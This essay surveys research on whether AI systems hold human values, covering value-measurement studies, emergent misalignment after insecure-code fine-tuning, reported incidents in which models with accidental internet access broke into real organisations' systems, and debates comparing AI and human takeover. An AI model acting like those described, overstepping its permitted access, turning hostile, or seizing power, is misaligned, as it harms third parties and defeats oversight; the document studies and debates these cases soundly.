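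In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants, and argues that for at least ten thousand years most of these have been in culture rather than DNA. Developers are now giving AI systems a tendency to value love, friendship, art, law and liberty, and systems that help build their successors will tend to pass it on. Hanson therefore calls AIs our descendants. He compares people who fear them to someone who would ban space travel because people living in space might one day outnumber those on Earth.

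This uses "descendants" more broadly than the argument about the future does, and the word alone doesn't establish whether such descendants would inherit human values. Until now, culture has always passed from one human brain to another, so its recipients already had most of what it takes to care about friendship or liberty. Psychopaths inherit the same culture as everyone else, but they learn its rules without acquiring much of the concern behind them.

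Hanson has accepted that AI could in principle have almost any values, but he expects AIs to take on social roles close to those of humans, at least for a while. A critic replied that human biology creates very strong biases towards certain values, if not hard limits, and that an AI system need not share those biases. Researchers can partly measure how far AI systems have absorbed human culture.

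### Putting Schwartz's questions to models

*Value Portrait* (2025) measured Schwartz's ten values in 44 language models and found that benevolence, security and self-direction ranked highest in most of them. All three were among the top four in Schwartz's samples of the general population.

Schwartz's circle also appears inside a model. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) looked for the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to each value. It separated what was common to expressing a value by default and expressing it when prompted from what differed between the two. Two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variation among the ten common directions, and related values clustered much as Schwartz's theory predicts. The directions that differed showed no circle.

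This is good evidence that the model has learned how human values fit together. But the circle appeared in the same part of the model that it uses to follow instructions, so the model may know how values relate without holding them. Similarly, an actor playing Macbeth has to know that ambition conflicts with loyalty, but he doesn't have to be ambitious himself.

Deriving values from models' own answers gives a somewhat different list. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) identified five: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Social responsibility correlated at 0.65 with Schwartz's benevolence, and risk-taking at −0.78 with security. Rationality had no close counterpart among Schwartz's ten values, as its correlation with each was below 0.5.

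In the largest comparison, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and set the results beside the answers of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They treated each country and each model as a cloud of points in a space with one dimension for each of Schwartz's values. For bell-shaped clouds, the distance they used works out as

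distance² = (gap between the averages)² + (a term for the difference in spread)

The two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart. Most models were further than that from even the country most similar to them, and differences in averages accounted for about 92% of the squared distance. Of 21 representative models, 11 also had less spread than any country.

The narrow spread is less striking than it sounds, because a country's spread comes from thousands of people and a model's comes from one system answering repeatedly. A single Norwegian who answered 150,000 times would presumably vary less than Norway does. The distance between averages is harder to dismiss. But some individuals are also far from every national average, and Zhang and colleagues placed most of the large commercial models nearest to a type of person who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction, which describes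 about a tenth of respondents.

This profile is also hard to reconcile with the benevolence and security that *Value Portrait* found. The two projects used different questions and models, so both results may be sound, but if so, a model's measured values depend a great deal on how one asks. A review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), raises the same worry. Theories of human values assume that a person's values stay fairly stable across situations, an assumption that is doubtful for models.

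Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) used forced choices for their paper *Utility Engineering*. They repeatedly asked models which of two events they would prefer, and tested whether the choices fitted a single scale. Each event x has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the predicted choice is

P(model chooses x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given point. If x is one unit better on average and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The larger the model, the better its choices fitted such a scale, and the less often it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

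No developer would have asked for some of the resulting preferences. The choices of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If asked directly, it would probably have said that all lives are equal. Imitation could still produce such choices, because a model can learn a consistent bias from text as easily as a consistent principle. But these choices show that a model can share a human concern, such as saving lives, and apply it with priorities that its stated views don't reveal.

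### The same case in two languages

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) tested whether models change their moral judgements when the language changes. Nine models judged 847 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 cases adapted from a Chinese collection. Each model judged every case in all four combinations, with the story in English or Chinese and the model's written reasoning in English or Chinese.

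In one case, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. On the Reddit cases, the share of narrators a model condemned shifted by an average of 7.2 percentage points when the language of the reasoning changed, and by 3.5 points when the language of the story changed.

To find out what had changed, Li and colleagues fitted an equation for each model:

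log odds of condemning = β₀ + β₁ × care + β₂ × loyalty + …

β₀ measures how severe the model is in general, and the other coefficients measure how much each moral concern affects its verdict. Language mainly changed β₀. The ranking of the concerns stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.88 between languages. If β₀ rises by 0.5, a 50% chance of condemnation becomes 62%, although the same concerns still matter most.

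A stable ranking of concerns is roughly what we would expect from an agent with values. The change in severity doesn't count strongly against this, because people also tend to give somewhat different verdicts when they think through a dilemma in a foreign language.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined whose values AI models carry from one language to another. They gave 13 openly available models moral cases in six languages and compared the answers with judgements collected from speakers of each language. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. They also analysed one model's reasoning closely and found that it appealed mostly to consequences in every language except Hindi, where duty came first. If AI systems inherit human culture, as Hanson says, these models seem to have inherited an English-speaking part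 of it more fully than the rest.

Farid and colleagues also compared more than 26,000 responses with the text used in training. Only about 3% of the wording matched, so the models were not reciting that text, though they could still have been imitating it in new words.

### Right answers for other reasons

A model might reach the same verdicts as people through different reasoning. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to judge 500 short cases and, for most of them, to pick the reasons for their verdict from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority of human judges in 88 to 89% of cases, about as often as the human judges agreed with one another.

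The models' reasons matched the judges' less well. In one case, someone who should pay cash at a toll booth says, "No because I stole this car." Every judge and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three judges called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models labelled it morally wrong. Across the cases about excuses, "irrelevant" was the judges' most common choice, at 38%, whereas the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The judges appealed to promise-keeping more than to any other principle in these cases, while the models made little use of it and appealed instead to harm, respect and justice.

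Such a difference could matter in new situations. If a model classifies broken promises as wrong because they are disrespectful, its judgments will match ours in ordinary cases but differ when someone breaks a promise politely.

But people also differ over reasons. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that both sides chose by the number that either side chose. In everyday cases, overlap averaged 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. In the cases about excuses, the figures were 0.27 and 0.24. Models thus differed from people only slightly more than people differed from each other, although the models all differed in much the same direction. The study had only five judges, all with a broadly Central European background. The trolley cases also show that the reasons people or models state may not be what produced their verdicts.

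### Six thousand lines of bad code

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model's apparent values can change very quickly. For *Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security holes without telling them. The examples contained no moral views. Afterwards, the model gave hostile or harmful answers to selected unrelated questions about 20% of the time, and sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. Researchers call this broad change in behavior after narrow training emergent misalignment.

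A second version of the experiment used the same code, but the user asked for insecure examples to use in a class. The model trained on this version did not become hostile, so the bad code alone did not cause the first model's hostility. The cause seems to have been what the code implied about the assistant. In human writing, someone who secretly sabotages a customer's work tends to be unpleasant in other ways too, and the first model probably learned to play that sort of character.

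If so, imitation and values are harder to separate than they first seemed, because imitation determined how the model behaved in situations its new training had not covered. People's characters can change too, but a programmer who takes a job writing bad software doesn't usually come to believe that humans should be enslaved. He still has his friends, his fears and his sympathy for people in pain. Belyaev needed about ten generations of strict selection to make his foxes tame, and EVR became a different man only after brain surgery. By contrast, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored a model like Betley's, so whatever holds a model's values in place seems to do little to prevent changes for better or worse.

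### What models did when they reached the internet

All these studies rely on what models write in reply to researchers. Evidence from what models do is rarer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). An outside partner had built simulated networks for the models to break into, and the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error gave the models internet access, and they broke into real organisations' systems. They were running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to released versions, as is normal in such tests.

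Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on with the task, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had already attributed the behaviour to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Such incidents seem to be uncommon in Anthropic's records. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. However, Claude may not judge its own behaviour reliably, and most of these transcripts offered no comparable opportunity. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while the model tried to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated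 network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

The instructions partly excuse the models' conduct in the four earlier incidents. Most people would forgive an actor who robbed a real bank because the director had told him it was a film set, but they would forgive him less if he had ignored signs that the customers were terrified. The models' conduct suggests strange priorities, with a test exercise ranked above other people's property. It does not suggest an alien goal, since people had given them the task. Motivated reasoning is also a very human fault, and a model could have learned it from us.

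In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 could conceivably predict human morality without caring about it. The incidents can't settle whether this is so, but they show why the difference between predicting and caring matters. A model that can explain why hacking strangers is wrong may still hack them, much as psychopaths can pass a test of moral knowledge and then rob someone.

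### Four times better

Few people have tried to quantify how much better or worse a future under AI control would be. In one online exchange, a participant guessed that, by their own values, human control of the future would be perhaps four times better than AI control, and that their own sole control would be about three times better than human control in general. By these guesses, the gap between one person and the rest of humanity is nearly as large as the gap between humanity and AI.

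This defender of human control gave several reasons. Humans share a learning system and a kind of upbringing, so other humans who thought carefully for a long time might well end up with similar values. An AI system might instead learn to do whatever earns reward in training, and could end up with very strange aims. Companies will also train AI for narrow commercial purposes. Someone else in the exchange argued that AI systems taking control against our wishes would show that we had had little control over their values, which weakens the argument that training will make them kind.

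The defender also cited the genetic bottleneck. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 0.8 gigabytes. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers of two bytes each takes up 2,000 gigabytes. An adult brain also stores far more than the genome, but each person has to learn nearly all of that afresh, starting from drives simple enough for genes to specify.

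The bottleneck could make human kindness less selective. Genes can't easily encode an instruction to pity only those who will return the favour, so people may have acquired a crude sympathy that also responds to strangers, animals and characters in novels. Training can shape a model much more precisely, so it might produce one that is considerate only in the situations where that behaviour was rewarded. The bottleneck explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is why people feel sympathy for strangers.

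The opponent in the exchange found the bottleneck interesting but most of the other reasons weak. The opponent argued that people also learn to act nicely because it benefits them, and that evolution selected them for reproductive success, which is no closer to universal benevolence than pleasing customers is. To the opponent, GPT-4 already seemed more altruistic than most people. The opponent also asked why "human" should be the category that counts, since people alive today and near-future AI systems both learn from twenty-first-century culture, unlike people in the twelfth century.

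The defender replied that other humans still seemed much closer in values than GPT-4 had been before its training as an assistant, but admitted to relying on messy intuitions that would take days to write up. The factor of four therefore reflects one person's judgement. The opponent's last point is strong on the scope and application of values, where a modern reader may well agree more with a chatbot than with a crusader. It is weaker on concerns such as love of one's children, which the crusader also had.

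### Who would seize power?

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which first appeared in January 2025, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson compares two disasters, one in which AI systems take over the world and one in which a person or small group uses AI to do so. He leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad.

He starts from the view that current models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, whereas developers reward models for being helpful and can monitor them almost constantly. However, most models and most people would never seize power, so the average model and the average person are the wrong ones to compare.

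An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose human values have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI values are better on average, at 1, but we know so little about them that the standard deviation is 3. If only those who score below −1 seize power, the AI systems that do so have worse values than the humans who do, averaging about −2.8 compared with −1.5.

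Davidson partly accepts this reasoning, but thinks that whether someone seizes power depends mainly on how much they respect laws, property and other people's freedom, and less on what they want the world to be like. An AI system could therefore lack that respect and still want broadly good things. A human who seized power would probably be vain and ruthless, and might be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson thinks AI systems are much less likely to value cruelty for its own sake, because evolution gave humans such motives and developers will try not to train them into AI.

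He has doubts about his own argument. Future models will learn much more from automatically graded tasks, which reward steady progress and tidy code. A system driven only to pursue those things might use the future for something of almost no value to us.

Some readers thought this worry was more serious than Davidson allowed. One pointed out that training often produces goals that nobody intended. In a well-known example, researchers tried to teach a system to recognise tumours, but it learned to recognise the rulers that doctors place beside them in photographs. This reader argued that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, because most things people want, whether love or cowering obedience, require other people. An AI system with unpredictable goals, the reader argued, might well cause extinction. Another reader answered that a Hitler with unlimited power might kill over 95%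 of humanity, and that a dictator could replace human company with AI systems that were funnier and more attractive.

Others doubted Davidson's claim that models are kinder than people. People talk more kindly than they act, and models have learned from their talk. A model that gives away imaginary money in an experiment also loses nothing, so it may look more generous than it would if it had something to lose. The claim is therefore strongest for conversation, where we have seen models most. Davidson's point about cruelty is harder to dismiss, because many people enjoy revenge and no evolved drive has ever led a model to enjoy it.

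### An anchor holds the bad things too

The values humans share include revenge, deference to superiors and favouring one's own family and group, as well as gratitude. If evolved architecture keeps our descendants loving their children, it may also keep them feuding with their neighbours and obeying bad rulers. All of this would count as staying close to our values under the argument about the future.

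Philosophers have asked whether values with such a history deserve our trust. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the problem with a story about a pill. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody once gave you a pill that causes this belief. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. An evolutionary debunking argument treats natural selection as the pill. Selection favoured values that helped our ancestors have surviving children, and would have done so whether or not those values were correct.

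Some of these arguments target a particular value or belief. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use one against egoism but think impartial benevolence survives it. Other arguments target our desire for retribution, or the belief that humans matter more than animals. The most ambitious version concludes that all our values are deeply mistaken. Dale and Saad think this version is probably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up so many beliefs at once. Critics also object that debunking would undermine too many of our other beliefs.

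One reply is that moral truths depend on human attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do. If so, evolution could not have misled us about morality. Dale and Saad doubt that this fully solves the problem, because our attitudes may include a wish to give up values that came from a bias.

A similar argument applies to AI. Training on human ratings rewards what raters like, and training on tasks rewards what works, so neither process tracks moral truth any better than evolution did. Dale and Saad warn that an AI system might revise its values after encountering a debunking argument, perhaps long after its developers had finished testing it. The system might also take such arguments too far. If it learned to distrust the belief that humans matter more than animals because that belief grew out of tribal feeling, it could reject the special importance of friends and family for the same reason.

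People seldom react like this. Someone can read Hamilton's rule, accept that her love for her son exists because it spread her ancestors' genes, and love him no less. Her drives sustain that love whether or not she can defend it. The same resistance to argument kept slaveholders comfortable despite good arguments against slavery, so it hinders moral progress as well as protecting people from bad reasoning. An AI system without this resistance might be easier to correct, but also easier to argue into doing something terrible.

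Dale and Saad favour what they call a parliamentary approach, in which several moral views share influence over what an AI system does. That would avoid relying on a single theory, but somebody still has to decide which views to include. A person who wants to keep sympathy and drop revenge needs a standard for choosing between them, and the ambitious debunking argument applies to that standard as well.
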